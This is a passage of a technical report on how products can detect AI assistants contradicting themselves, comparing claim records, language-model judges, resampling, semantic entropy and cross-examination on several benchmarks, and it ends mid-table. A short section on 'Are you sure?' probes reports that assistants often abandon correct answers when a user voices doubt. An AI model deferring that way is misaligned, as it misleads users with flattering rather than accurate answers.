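Shil and Samui demonstrate the system on a conversation about skipping breakfast. In its first reply, the assistant says that skipping breakfast slows metabolism. In the second, it adds that skipping breakfast triggers a "conservation mode", which is compatible with the first reply, so no rule fires. The third reply is about carbohydrates as a fuel source. In the fourth, the assistant says that skipping breakfast has no effect on metabolic rate.

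The system matches the subject with the existing entry for skipping breakfast and finds that "metabolic rate" and "metabolism" are similar. "Has no effect" contains a negation and "slows" doesn't, so the first rule fires and flags a contradiction with a confidence of 0.95. The reply is relevant and fits the topic, so without the flag its overall quality score would have been 0.615, just above the pass mark of 0.60. The flag caps the score at 0.40. The system then outputs what Shil and Samui call a contradiction certificate, which contains both triples, the rule that fired and its confidence.

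The rules are easy to inspect, but they have problems. As published, the negation rule compares the objects of two claims but not their relations. It would therefore flag "skipping breakfast slows metabolism" and "skipping breakfast does not stop metabolism" with the same confidence of 0.95, even though the two claims are compatible.

The drift rule is riskier still. In the breakfast example, it gives the harmless reply about carbohydrates a logic score of 0.55. Shil and Samui say this reply still passes, but their rule caps any reply with a logic score below 0.60 at 0.40, so it should fail. A rule that picks up vague changes of direction may be useful for scoring a conversation, but a product that tells users "at least one of these is wrong" should leave it out.

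Before applying the rules, SKG-Eval checks whether the user requested a revision, using signals such as "change", "replace", "update", "switch" and "instead". If the user writes "Please change the main dish to salmon", the system sets aside the earlier triple about tacos and doesn't count the new dish as a contradiction.

A filter that responds to these words alone would sometimes suppress real contradictions. For example, "Does the dose change if I take D in the evening?" contains "change" but doesn't ask for a different dose. If the assistant then doubled the dose, the filter could hide the mistake. Shil and Samui list misread revision requests among the system's failures, without saying how common they are. The filter also checks only the user's message, so it doesn't account for cases where the assistant openly corrects itself. A language model could handle both problems better than a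 word list by identifying which stored claim, if any, the user or the assistant meant to replace.

### How good is the evidence for SKG-Eval?

On Shil and Samui's own contradiction test, SKG-Eval had a mean F1 of 79.8%, compared with 60.4% for a GPT-4o judge that received the whole conversation. The gap was widest for negation (89% against 62%) and changed numbers (71% against 47%).

These figures are weak evidence that a record works better than a judge, because Shil and Samui wrote each of the six sessions to trigger a particular part of their system. When they switched off the negation rule, F1 on negation fell from 89% to 41%. This confirms that the rule works on examples written for it, but gives little evidence about contradictions in general. One session labels "I wash dirty dishes" and "I sweep the kitchen floor" as strongly diverging, though most people who do one also do the other.

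The comparison also puts the judge at a disadvantage. The judge is prompted to rate the reply from 1 to 5, with contradiction as one of several reasons for a low score, and is never asked directly whether two statements conflict. In the much larger VISTA test, GPT-4o reached 74.5% as a plain judge. The datasets differ, but a direct question would probably have narrowed the gap.

Shil and Samui have better evidence from MultiChallenge, a public benchmark of long conversations. SKG-Eval's scores for whole conversations correlated at 0.74 with human ratings, compared with 0.61 for the GPT-4o judge with access to the history. They also report that the other methods got worse as conversations grew longer, while SKG-Eval held steady. But the ratings cover overall quality, including whether each reply answers the question, so only part of the advantage can come from finding contradictions. When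 the researchers removed the step that matches names across replies, the correlation fell to 0.67.

The clearest advantage is cost. Scoring took 0.31 seconds per reply and cost $0.71 for 1,000 replies, compared with 1.40 seconds and $27.10 for the judge. Part of the difference comes from using a smaller model for extraction, and a cheaper judge would reduce it.

### When a record is worth its cost

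The VISTA test gives good reason not to build a record when the conversation is short and the checking model is strong. GPT-5 did better as a plain judge, simply reading the dialogue, and a plain judge is far easier to build and maintain. A record makes more sense when a product must use a weaker model, perhaps to save money or to keep conversations on its own servers. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B both did better with the full pipeline than as plain judges. The builder should still compare the two methods on the product's own conversations, with a realistic base rate of contradictions, because the extra contradictions the pipeline catches may come with too many false alarms.

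A record of claims also suits long sessions. If each exchange has 300 tokens and a judge rereads everything after every reply, it processes 16,500 tokens over 10 replies and about 1.5 million over 100. Reusing the model's stored processing of earlier text, as Oh and colleagues do with their shared document, reduces this work but doesn't eliminate it. With a record, the work per reply stays roughly constant. It is much less certain that a record also helps the judge find more contradictions in long sessions, because the RGM dialogues are too short to test this and SKG-Eval's results on long dialogues measure overall quality.

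A record is also useful if the warning has to quote both statements. A judge's yes doesn't identify the two conflicting passages, and a judge asked to quote them may reword them. A record that stores sentence numbers can supply the exact words and link to both replies.

A product can use the record just to find suspicious pairs and leave the final decision to a judge, which sees the two original sentences and the messages around them, including the user's questions. *CLASH* reports that false positives fell from 29 to 5 when its final judge received the surrounding clauses as well as the pair itself. This works in policy documents because the exception to a rule is often right next to it. In a conversation, the nearby text could show that the user had switched from asking about the adult dose to asking about the child's.

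If a user or reviewer decides that both statements can stand, the product should record that too. Zahweh and colleagues let the user keep two conflicting passages and give them a shared tag, which marks the pair as a known conflict so the system doesn't send it to the judge again. In a chat product, the same tag could stop a dismissed warning from reappearing whenever the assistant repeats one of the claims.

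## Letting a language model read the whole conversation

The simplest contradiction check needs neither a claim record nor a trained classifier. After each reply, the product sends the conversation to a language-model judge, which returns a verdict, the two conflicting passages and a short reason. For the invented drug D, the prompt could read:

> Check whether the assistant's latest reply contradicts anything else the assistant said in this conversation, including in the same reply. Answer "yes" only if the assistant states both things as fact, they concern the same thing under the same conditions, and they cannot both be true. Ignore changes that the user asked for or that the assistant openly acknowledged. Give your reason first, then copy the two passages exactly, and finish with "yes", "no" or "cannot tell".

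The judge's output might be:

```
reason:  Both passages give the usual adult starting dose of D, but
         the amounts differ. The question about timing does not
         explain the change.
quote 1: "Adults start on 200 mg once a day"
quote 2: "take the 400 mg starting dose an hour before bed"
verdict: yes
```

The model gives its reason before its verdict because it writes from left to right, so a verdict written first couldn't be based on the reason. Tang and colleagues use the same order in their prompts for judges.

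Exact quotations let software reject invented evidence. If the judge quotes a dose of 300 mg that the assistant never gave, a text search won't find it in the assistant's replies, and the product shows no warning. The search also rejects quotations from the user's messages. It doesn't check whether two real quotations conflict, so there will still be some false alarms.

The search should be strict about words and numbers. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of contradictory documents, accepted any quotation with a word-based similarity of at least 0.8 because it found that models don't always copy sentences exactly. That is reasonable for scoring a test but risky for a warning. "The usual adult starting dose of D is 200 mg once a day" and the same sentence with 400 mg share 12 of 13 words, which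 gives a similarity of about 0.92 if all words count equally. A product can ignore differences in spacing and punctuation, or ask the judge for sentence numbers, as Jarvis does.

### Detecting, explaining and rewriting

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the sequence of detecting a contradiction, explaining it and then rewriting the dialogue in *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*. They had ChatGPT write 6,130 short dialogues in which one speaker contradicts themselves, for example by saying that they can't handle spicy food and later that they eat it almost every day. Each dialogue came with an explanation of the contradiction. They then trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to detect contradictions and explain them.

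Without this training, the models detected contradictions poorly. LLaMA3-8B flagged 96% of the contradictory dialogues but classified only half of all dialogues correctly, so it must have flagged most of the consistent ones too. Training raised its accuracy to 97%. It also raised the share of satisfactory explanations, measured by similarity to reference explanations, from 24% to 80%.

The 97% may overstate how well the trained models detect contradictions. ChatGPT wrote the contradictory dialogues, but the clean ones came from two older collections of human conversations. A model could therefore do well partly by recognising ChatGPT's style.

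In the last step, a model rewrote the dialogues. A trained detector classed 49% of the test dialogues as contradictory before they were rewritten. After the trained model rewrote them, the detector classed 5% to 8% as contradictory when the model had received no explanation, and 4% to 5% when it had received one. So the explanations helped a little, at least as measured by a detector of the same kind as the rewriting models.

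Rewriting can make a dialogue consistent but still wrong. One of Wen and colleagues' two strategies changes the later statement to agree with the earlier one. For D, this would change 400 mg to 200 mg even if 400 mg were right, and the user would lose the only sign that something was wrong. Wen and colleagues say their method is resource-intensive to use in real dialogue and better suited to helping detect contradictions.

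Later models don't need the special training for many uses. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) lists prompting without examples and collaboration between several models among the newer approaches. Given only a prompt, GPT-5 found 87% of the contradictions in Sato and colleagues' chatbot replies. A single call can now return the verdict, explanation and quotations, which a product can show to the user instead of rewriting anything.

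### Judging contradictory documents

Two 2026 studies tested judges on ContraDoc, a collection of news articles, Wikipedia texts and stories. It has 449 documents with a planted self-contradiction and 442 without one. The documents average about 37 sentences, roughly the length of a short conversation, but each has a single author and no user who might ask for a change.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.2-90B to give a verdict and identify the contradictory sentences. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's gpt-6-sol with five decision models. A decision model chooses from a fixed list of verdicts and returns a probability for each. Because it writes no text, it is fast and cheap to run, but it can't quote the conversation or explain its verdict.

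| Judge | Contradictory documents flagged | Clean documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one prompt | 76% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, majority vote over several runs | 79% | 30% |
| GPT-4o, asked to review its first verdict | 67% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2-90B, one prompt | 62% | 25% |
| gpt-6-sol | 69% | 13% |
| pplx-decider (decision model) | 55% | 5% |
| jev (decision model) | 51% | 14% |
| gpt-6-luna (decision model) | 44% | 8% |
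| clef (decision model) | 27% | 1% |
| d1 (decision model) | 19% | 2% |

Surprisingly, gpt-6-sol did hardly better than GPT-4o with a review step, even though GPT-4o is a 2024 model. The prompts differed, and Liu, Xue and colleagues told gpt-6-sol to give no explanation, which may have held it back. They also tried only one prompt for each type of error. A newer judge won't necessarily do well on a bare yes-or-no question.

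None of these judges would be precise enough to use alone if contradictions are rare. At a base rate of 1%, precision would be about 5% for gpt-6-sol, 10% for pplx-decider, and about 20% for clef, although clef misses nearly three-quarters of the contradictions.

**Explicit and implicit conflicts.** Each contradiction was planted by either inserting a new sentence or replacing an existing one. The judges detected insertions far more often than replacements, at 93% against 53% for gpt-6-sol and 91% against 32% for pplx-decider. An insertion presumably leaves the original statement in place, so the document contains two sentences that plainly contradict each other. A replacement removes the original sentence, so the new one conflicts only with what the rest of the text says or implies.

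Detection rates also varied with the kind of contradiction. The best judge, gpt-6-sol, found 90% of the contradictions involving negation or numbers, 71% of those involving other content or facts, and 40% of those involving opinions or emotions. These results are fairly encouraging for a product that warns mainly about doses, dates and prices, but less so for cases where an assistant only assumes a dose while answering another question.

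**Finding the right sentences.** When GPT-4o correctly flagged a document as contradictory, its quotations included the planted sentence only 70% of the time. In the other 30% of cases, a user would see two sentences that may not conflict at all. Across all contradictory documents, including those it missed, GPT-4o quoted the planted sentence 54% of the time.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues also measured what share of the quoted sentences were correct, and GPT-4o scored only 35% on the documents it correctly flagged. But ContraDoc marks just the planted sentence as evidence, while the model was told to quote the sentences that contradict each other. A judge that quoted exactly the right pair would therefore score 50%, because the other sentence would count as wrong even though a warning needs both.

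To improve the quotations, the researchers deleted the quoted sentences from the document and asked the judge again, repeating this until it found no more contradictions. This raised the share of contradictory documents where GPT-4o quoted the planted sentence from 54% to 63%, but it now quoted more than six sentences per document. A final call to pick out the most suspicious sentences reduced the number quoted to 2.3 per document and the share to 57%. That is a small gain for about three retries and a filtering call, and the false-alarm rate stays at 40%.

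When a text contains several contradictions, a model judging it often finds one and overlooks the rest. Tan, Zhang and colleagues joined pairs of documents that each contained one planted contradictory sentence. With a majority vote over several runs, GPT-4o flagged 88% of the joined documents but quoted both planted sentences in fewer than 5%. In a product, the model could likewise report an old contradiction and miss a new one, which is a good reason to ask it only about the latest reply.

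### Judging whole conversations

Tang and colleagues' RankJudge benchmark tests judges on pairs of conversations about the same document. In each pair, one conversation has a single subtle flaw planted in one of the assistant's replies. A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, locates the flawed reply and names the type of flaw. There are seven types, including evasive answers and needless refusals, and 88 of the 652 published pairs contain a self-contradiction.

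GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations and was instructed to hide each self-contradiction behind different wording, so that readers would have to compare two replies to notice it. A checking step then removed pairs with extra flaws or unsupported claims. All 21 judges gave the same verdict on only two of the 96 self-contradiction pairs that passed, so nearly every pair was too hard for at least one judge but not for all of them.

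Tang and colleagues rate judges and pairs on one scale, as chess players are rated. A judge with rating R is right about a pair with difficulty D with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − R)/400)).

The last column gives this formula's result for a pair with a difficulty of 1500, which is about the median for the two hardest types of flaw. Self-contradiction is not one of them.

| Judge | Rating | Chance of a fully correct answer at difficulty 1500 |
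|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1959 | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1867 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1706 | 77% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1695 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1510 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1307 | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 1% |

These ratings combine all seven types of flaw, and the models date from May 2026 or earlier. The weakest judges often noticed a problem but mislabelled it, calling many self-contradictions evasion. These errors would matter less in a product that checks only for contradictions.

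The test is also easier than a product's task in two ways. The judge is told that exactly one of the two conversations has a flaw, so it can never raise a false alarm about a pair without one. It also receives the reference document. Since the earlier statement is correct, the judge could find many of the contradictions by checking the later statement against the document, without comparing the two replies.

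In a smaller test that was closer to real use, the judges scored one conversation at a time from 1 to 10, without knowing whether it had a flaw. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored clean conversations more than 4 points above flawed ones, but the gap was below 1 point for the three weakest judges. With such a small gap, any threshold would probably miss many flawed conversations or flag many clean ones.

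Better prompts may not fix a weak judge. Tang and colleagues tried four revised prompts on Claude Opus 4.7, including one that told it to count contradictions even when they concern side remarks and another that made it answer five diagnostic questions before choosing. None made it perform as well as the older Opus 4.6 with the standard prompt. The researchers suspect that Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how long to think, settled on its answers too quickly. However, GPT-4o's results on ContraDoc improved a lot when it reviewed its verdict in a second call, so an extra step can still be worth testing.

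### Setting up the judge

In RankJudge, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each ranked higher at spotting contradictions in conversations they had written themselves. Claude ranked third on its own conversations and eleventh on GPT-5.5's, while GPT-5.5 ranked second on its own and seventh on Claude's. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on both sets. This is weak support for letting an assistant judge itself, because the models planted the flaws in these conversations on purpose, and a model may find it easier to recognise its own idea of a subtle flaw than a mistake it made by accident. A different model is the safer default, provided it is at least as good a judge.

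The judge can check every reply or only factual ones. Skipping replies such as "You're welcome" saves money and gives the judge fewer chances to raise a false alarm. The filter should classify replies rather than questions. D's second dose came in an answer about what time to take the drug, so a filter that passed only questions about doses would have missed it.

Checking a reply before the user sees it can stop a wrong answer from reaching them, but it delays every reply. On ContraDoc and a set of reasoning problems, gpt-6-sol took 2.2 seconds on average to return a verdict without quotations, and pplx-decider took 0.28 seconds. Checking after display adds no delay, but the user may act on the reply before the warning appears. It seems reasonable to hold back only replies where a mistake could do serious harm, such as those about medicines, and check the rest while the user reads.

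A language model judge that receives only the last few exchanges can't find a conflict with anything earlier. But a longer transcript contains more harmless passages that look like conflicts. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) provides indirect evidence from a related task, in which a judge decides whether any stored memory is relevant enough to mention. As the store grew from 8 to 2,048 memories, the false-alarm rate of a 14-billion-parameter judge rose from 0.3% to 4%, and the share of relevant memories it found fell from 37% to 28%. Part of that drop came from the search that chose which memories the judge would read.

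Giving the model the full transcript seems better than giving it a limited window of turns, because a window would miss contradictions between distant turns, which users are least likely to notice themselves. For very long sessions, a record of the assistant's claims is more suitable.

**Cost** In an example conversation of 20 exchanges, each exchange has 300 tokens. The judge's instructions add 200 tokens to every check, and the judge writes 100 tokens per check. Liu, Xue and colleagues give list prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for gpt-6-sol, and $0.02 per million input tokens for pplx-decider, whose output costs almost nothing.

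| Setup | Input tokens | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol reads the full transcript after every reply | 67,000 | 15.4 cents |
| gpt-6-sol reads the last five exchanges after every reply | 31,000 | 8.2 cents |
| gpt-6-sol reads the full transcript once, at the end | 6,200 | 1.3 cents |
| pplx-decider reads the full transcript after every reply | 67,000 | 0.13 cents |
| pplx-decider checks every reply, and gpt-6-sol rechecks the 5% it flags | 70,350 | 0.9 cents |

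A judge that reasons at length costs more. At 1,000 output tokens per check, the first setup would cost 33 cents. A token count of this size is realistic, since Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 1,700 output tokens per pair in RankJudge. Discounts for text the model has already processed would lower the input cost.

The two-stage setup has the most attractive price, and gpt-6-sol can supply the quotations that pplx-decider can't. But as the first-pass filter, pplx-decider would miss some contradictions, and it missed 45% of those in ContraDoc. Liu, Xue and colleagues tested a related setup in which a decision model passes its least certain cases to another decision model. This improved accuracy on factual errors, but pplx-decider alone did best on logical inconsistencies.

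### Where judges remain unreliable

A judge may give different verdicts on the same conversation from one run to the next. Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs lowered GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on ContraDoc from 40% to 30% but raised Llama's from 25% to 34%, so it isn't a reliable fix, and it multiplies the cost. A builder can measure the inconsistency by running the judge five times on the same few hundred conversations and counting how often the verdict changes.

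Changing the judge's version can also change the results. In *UTILMEM* (2026), a benchmark for conversational memory, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scored the same 1,717 answers from 1 to 10. Their scores correlated well but differed by more than one point on 17% of the answers. If a product warns users when an answer scores below a fixed threshold, an update to the judge could noticeably change how many warnings they see. The builder should keep the version fixed and repeat the tests before switching.

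The judge's confidence is a poor guide to which verdicts to trust. Across all five types of error that Liu, Xue and colleagues tested, gpt-6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its mistakes. Showing only high-confidence warnings would still leave most of the false ones.

A judge can also make the same factual errors as the assistant, and so miss contradictions that depend on outside knowledge. If an assistant calls a dessert vegetarian and then lists gelatine as an ingredient, a judge that also treats gelatine as plant-based will not flag the conflict.

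A second model helps here because different models share only some of their factual errors, but it may still misjudge the same cases as the first. Although pplx-decider and gpt-6-sol come from different companies, about half of the logical-inconsistency items that at least one of them got wrong were items that both got wrong. When they checked answers against a source text, this overlap was 13%.

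Weak judges often flag too much, as the untrained LLaMA3-8B did, but d1 and clef missed most contradictions. A judge can have either fault and still have high overall accuracy, so a builder needs to measure missed contradictions and false alarms separately.

How specific the question is may matter as well as how capable the judge is. Scale Labs, which made the MultiChallenge benchmark, found that leading models of the GPT-4o period agreed very poorly with human raters when given a full conversation and a general request to evaluate the reply. Agreement was fair when the judge instead received specific criteria written for each conversation. Gupta and Siegel report in *MultiChallenge Update* that a later judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched human ratings better. A product's developers can't write new criteria by hand for every conversation, but they can have the judge answer a narrow question, such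 as whether two quoted doses can both be right for the same patient.

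## Asking the model again to expose disagreement

Most conversations never return to the same fact, so even an excellent judge often has no second statement to compare with the first. If a user asks for the starting dose of D once and then changes the subject, a passive check can't catch a wrong answer. An active check creates a second statement by asking the model again. The user doesn't normally see that statement, which affects what a disagreement means and what a warning can show.

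### Comparing a reply with fresh samples

One early method assumes that a model repeats facts it has learned, while details it has made up vary from one answer to the next. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, tested several versions, and the most accurate works as follows:

1. Send the user's request to the model another 20 times, with randomness switched on.
2. For each sentence of the original reply, ask a language model whether each new reply supports it. A "yes" scores 0 and a "no" scores 1.
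3. Average the 20 scores. The higher the average, the more likely the sentence is to be false.

The test used 238 encyclopedia-style passages written by GPT-3, in which 73% of the sentences contained an error. The method's precision in flagging those sentences, averaged over all levels of recall, was about 93%, compared with 73% for flagging at random. Its average precision in identifying accurate sentences was 67%, compared with 27% for random guessing.

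Checking a typical passage of eight sentences this way takes 160 judgements as well as the 20 new replies. Four replies work nearly as well, since the correlation between the scores for whole passages and human ratings was 0.76 with four and 0.78 with 20. The correlation rose to 0.86 when Manakul and colleagues instead compared the passages with the opening paragraph of the matching Wikipedia article, so a product that has a reliable source should check answers against it.

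A high score doesn't prove a contradiction, because a new reply can fail to support a sentence by leaving the fact out. If the original reply correctly says that D went on sale in 1994 and 18 of the 20 new replies don't mention the date, the sentence scores at least 0.9.

The NLI version, which takes less compute and is almost as accurate, can make a similar mistake. It leaves the neutral score out of the softmax and computes exp(C) / (exp(E) + exp(C)). Suppose a pair has raw scores of E = −1 for entailment, N = 3 for neutral and C = 0 for contradiction. The full softmax gives a contradiction probability of 0.05, but the shortened one gives 0.73. A builder who wants to tell users that at least one answer is wrong should keep the neutral score.

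### Rewriting one sentence at a time

Mündler and colleagues needed fewer samples because their fill-in-the-gap method makes the second statement cover the same detail as the first. The method produced at least one contradiction for 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences, 17.7% of ChatGPT's, and 22.9% of those from Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model.

Users would not have seen these contradictions. Their frequency depended on how the researchers asked ChatGPT for the second sentence. Only 0.2% of sentences led to a contradiction when they asked it to rephrase the original, compared with 5.1% when they asked it to continue the text and 10.3% when they had it write and answer its own questions.

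The judge, also ChatGPT, had an F1 of about 80% across the models. Its recall on ChatGPT's own sentences rose from 65% to 83% when it explained its reasoning before giving a verdict. The whole check used 79 times as many tokens as the original text, so a passage of 259 tokens took about 20,000 to check. A passive check looks for contradictions between different parts of a text. Mündler and colleagues left those to future work.

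### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and cluster together those that entail each other, given the question. "200 mg once a day" and "Start with 0.2 g daily" should share a cluster, while "400 mg once a day" should start a new one. To save computation, the algorithm compares each new answer with only one member of each cluster.

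When the product can't see the model's probabilities, it can use the share of answers in each cluster, p, and calculate

semantic entropy = −Σ p log₂ p,

where Σ means adding up the results for all clusters. With log₂, the unit is bits.

Suppose that ten answers about the starting dose of D fall into clusters of 6, 3 and 1.

| Answer | Count | p | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mg | 6 | 0.6 | 0.442 |
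| 400 mg | 3 | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| 300 mg | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |
| **Total** | **10** | **1.0** | **1.295** |

Ten matching answers would give 0 bits, and ten different ones would give 3.32.

The total measures disagreement across all the samples, so it is 1.295 whether the user saw the common answer of 200 mg or the rare one of 300 mg. It also doesn't translate directly into a chance of error. A split of 5 and 5 between two answers gives only 1 bit, although at most half of the samples can be right. For a warning, a builder could also count the samples that disagree with the answer on the screen, which is four of the ten for 200 mg and nine for 300 mg.

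Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It averaged an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from exact wording. The models, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, are now old.

Clustering can cause false alarms. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the algorithm put the answers in separate clusters and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. A product can avoid this by flagging only clusters that contradict each other.

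Longer replies need an extra step, because two samples of the same biography may cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues break a reply into claims and have a language model write questions for each claim that the claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three times, and the original claim counts as a fourth answer. This avoids SelfCheckGPT's problem with omitted facts, because every new answer concerns the fact in question.

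The method can detect uncertainty only when the sampled answers disagree. Models trained to follow instructions may give answers with nearly the same meaning even when they are uncertain, according to *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026). Adding randomness makes the answers more varied, but it also adds computation and instability.

Even so, sampling can reveal uncertainty that a model's word probabilities don't. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a very small Qwen model chose option D with almost complete certainty, but the correct answer was B. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, which have an entropy of 1.922 bits. This was above the threshold of 1.343, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which got it right. The ten answers about D, at 1.295 bits, would have fallen just below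 that threshold.

### Cross-examination

Another active check is to ask the model about facts that would have to be true if its answer were right. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) does this with two roles, an examiner and an examinee, which can be the same model with different prompts. The examiner receives a claim and writes questions about it, and the examinee answers them one at a time. The examiner can then ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds before deciding whether the claim is correct.

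In one example, the claim is that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, and whether Hera has any connection with marriage. The examinee now answers that the god is Hymenaeus and that Hera is the goddess of marriage, so the examiner rejects the claim.

With ChatGPT in both roles and a majority vote over three examinations, the method caught 76% to 84% of wrong answers on four sets of factual questions. Of the answers it flagged, 82% to 87% were wrong. Each examination took about seven questions on average, so a vote took about 21. When Cohen and colleagues removed the follow-up questions in a test with GPT-3, the share of wrong answers caught fell by 6 to 10 percentage points.

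The examiner's precision would be lower for a more accurate assistant. On one set of trivia questions, ChatGPT was wrong 23% of the time, and the published figures imply that the examiner rejected about 4% of its correct answers. If an assistant were wrong only 5% of the time and the examiner performed equally well, about half of the rejected answers would be correct.

Cross-examination fails when the model's wrong answers are consistent with each other. In one case, the model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. When the examiner asked how many it has, the model again answered eight and added that three edges meet at each, which is true of a cube. The answers were consistent, but an octahedron has six vertices. Cohen and colleagues inspected cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, and in about 80% of them the model had given at least one wrong answer during the questioning.

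### Why "Are you sure?" is a poor probe

Cohen and colleagues also asked ChatGPT whether it was sure its claim was correct, and told it to answer yes or no. This caught only 18% to 36% of its wrong claims, because it usually said yes. Telling ChatGPT in advance to answer "I don't know" when unsure caught 52% to 67%, but 30% to 51% of the answers flagged this way were not errors.

Asking "Are you sure?" in an ongoing conversation can be misleading, because assistants often abandon correct answers when a user expresses doubt. A changed answer may reflect uncertainty, or the model may simply be deferring to the user.

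Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and is uncertain about 5 of the wrong ones. Repeating each question neutrally changes only those 5 answers. Suppose that asking "Are you sure?" changes those 5 too, but also makes the assistant abandon 20% of the other 95. That adds 19 changes, 18 of them to correct answers. Only 6 of the 24 changed answers were wrong to begin with, so precision falls from 100% to 25%. A new version that gives in less often would trigger fewer warnings even if it made just as many mistakes.

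A better probe asks for the fact in a new conversation, without any hint of doubt or the earlier answer, which the model might just repeat. For D, it would be "What is the usual adult starting dose of D?" The question must still include any conditions that affect the answer, such as the patient's age. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that only 10 of 171 real security and privacy prompts, taken from 100 conversations, depended on earlier messages.

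### How much newer models disagree with themselves

Kim and colleagues asked five models 270 real security and privacy questions, ten times each. They extracted the passages that addressed each question and used an NLI model to compare all 45 pairs of answers. They counted a question as consistently answered if the average entailment score was above 0.5.

| Model | Questions answered consistently | Average quality out of 10 |
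|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 97.4% | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 8.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.4% | 8.52 |
| Claude 4.7 | 92.2% | 8.47 |
| Qwen 3 | 89.6% | 7.90 |

The most consistent model gave the worst answers. When users asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, two answers from Claude 4.7 contradicted each other, although both scored at least 9 for quality. According to one, HTTPS guarantees encryption and validates the domain, while according to the other, it guarantees only encryption.

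The cutoff of 0.5 is lenient. Suppose each pair of answers scores 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If seven of the ten answers agree and the other three agree on something else, 24 of the 45 pairs match, for an average of 0.53. The question then counts as consistently answered, even though 30% of users would get the other answer. But some of the inconsistent answers differed only in how specific they were. The table therefore doesn't show the share of questions on which resampling would find a contradiction.

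### Whether agreement predicts accuracy

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examines how well agreement predicts accuracy, using 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course collected the answers, each putting every assigned question to the models 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition.

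Agreement predicted accuracy only weakly. The rank correlation between them ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that more agreement always went with more accuracy. On 77% of GPQA questions, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong for 48% of those questions.

In a smaller test with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions, the corresponding error rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ding couldn't control the randomness of the Claude models, and a few of the questions may have wrong answer keys. GPQA questions are meant to be very hard, so repeated answers to everyday questions should be wrong much less often.

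Repeating a question word for word can make a model look more certain than it is. Ding shuffled the answer options of 48 questions, and GPT-4.1's most common choice stayed the same across all orderings for only 56% of the questions. A product could likewise reword its repeat questions without changing their meaning.

A test on financial questions shows how much the results depend on the model. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) resampled answers eight times and treated an answer as confident only if all eight agreed. Qwen3-8B was wrong 30% of the time, and 19% of all its answers were both wrong and unanimous. Flagging every answer that wasn't unanimous would therefore have caught only about 37% of its errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, which was wrong 40% of the time, the same check would have caught about 87% of errors. But it would have flagged 64% of all Llama's answers, and nearly half of those flagged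 were correct.

When models judged their own work, the link that Mancoridis and Hitzig found between consistency and repeated mistakes appeared only in comparisons between models. Within one model, consistency on a concept didn't predict where it would make mistakes. This kind of consistency score is therefore a poor guide to which of an assistant's answers need a warning.

### Asking a different model

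A different model may not share the assistant's self-consistent errors, so a product can ask it the same question and compare the answers. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the wrong one may be the second model's.

Suppose the assistant is wrong 5% of the time and the second model 15%. If their errors are independent and they never give the same wrong answer, they disagree on 19.25% of questions. The assistant is wrong in only 26% of those disagreements. If the second model is also wrong 5% of the time, the assistant is wrong in 51% of disagreements. The second model should therefore be at least as accurate as the assistant on the questions the product checks.

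Tan and colleagues found a similar advantage for stronger models when they used a second model's internal activity to detect self-consistent errors. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, detection without a second model had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a small Llama model raised it to 0.845, a large Qwen model to 0.869, and a large Llama model to 0.879, the highest of the four second models tested. Size mattered more than family in this test, though it covered only those four models and one set of questions.

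Models from different companies also share errors. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got one of Ding's questions wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 of 14 times (71%). Chance would have produced about 38%, given how often each model chose each wrong option. This is consistent with the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues reported for two other models, because their figure includes questions the second model answered correctly and their questions weren't multiple-choice. Since models can share errors, a product shouldn't present agreement between two models as confirmation.

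### Passive and active checks compared

| | Passive check | Repeated sampling | Cross-examination | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Facts that come up more than once | Any claim that can become a question | Any claim that can become a question | Any claim that can become a question |
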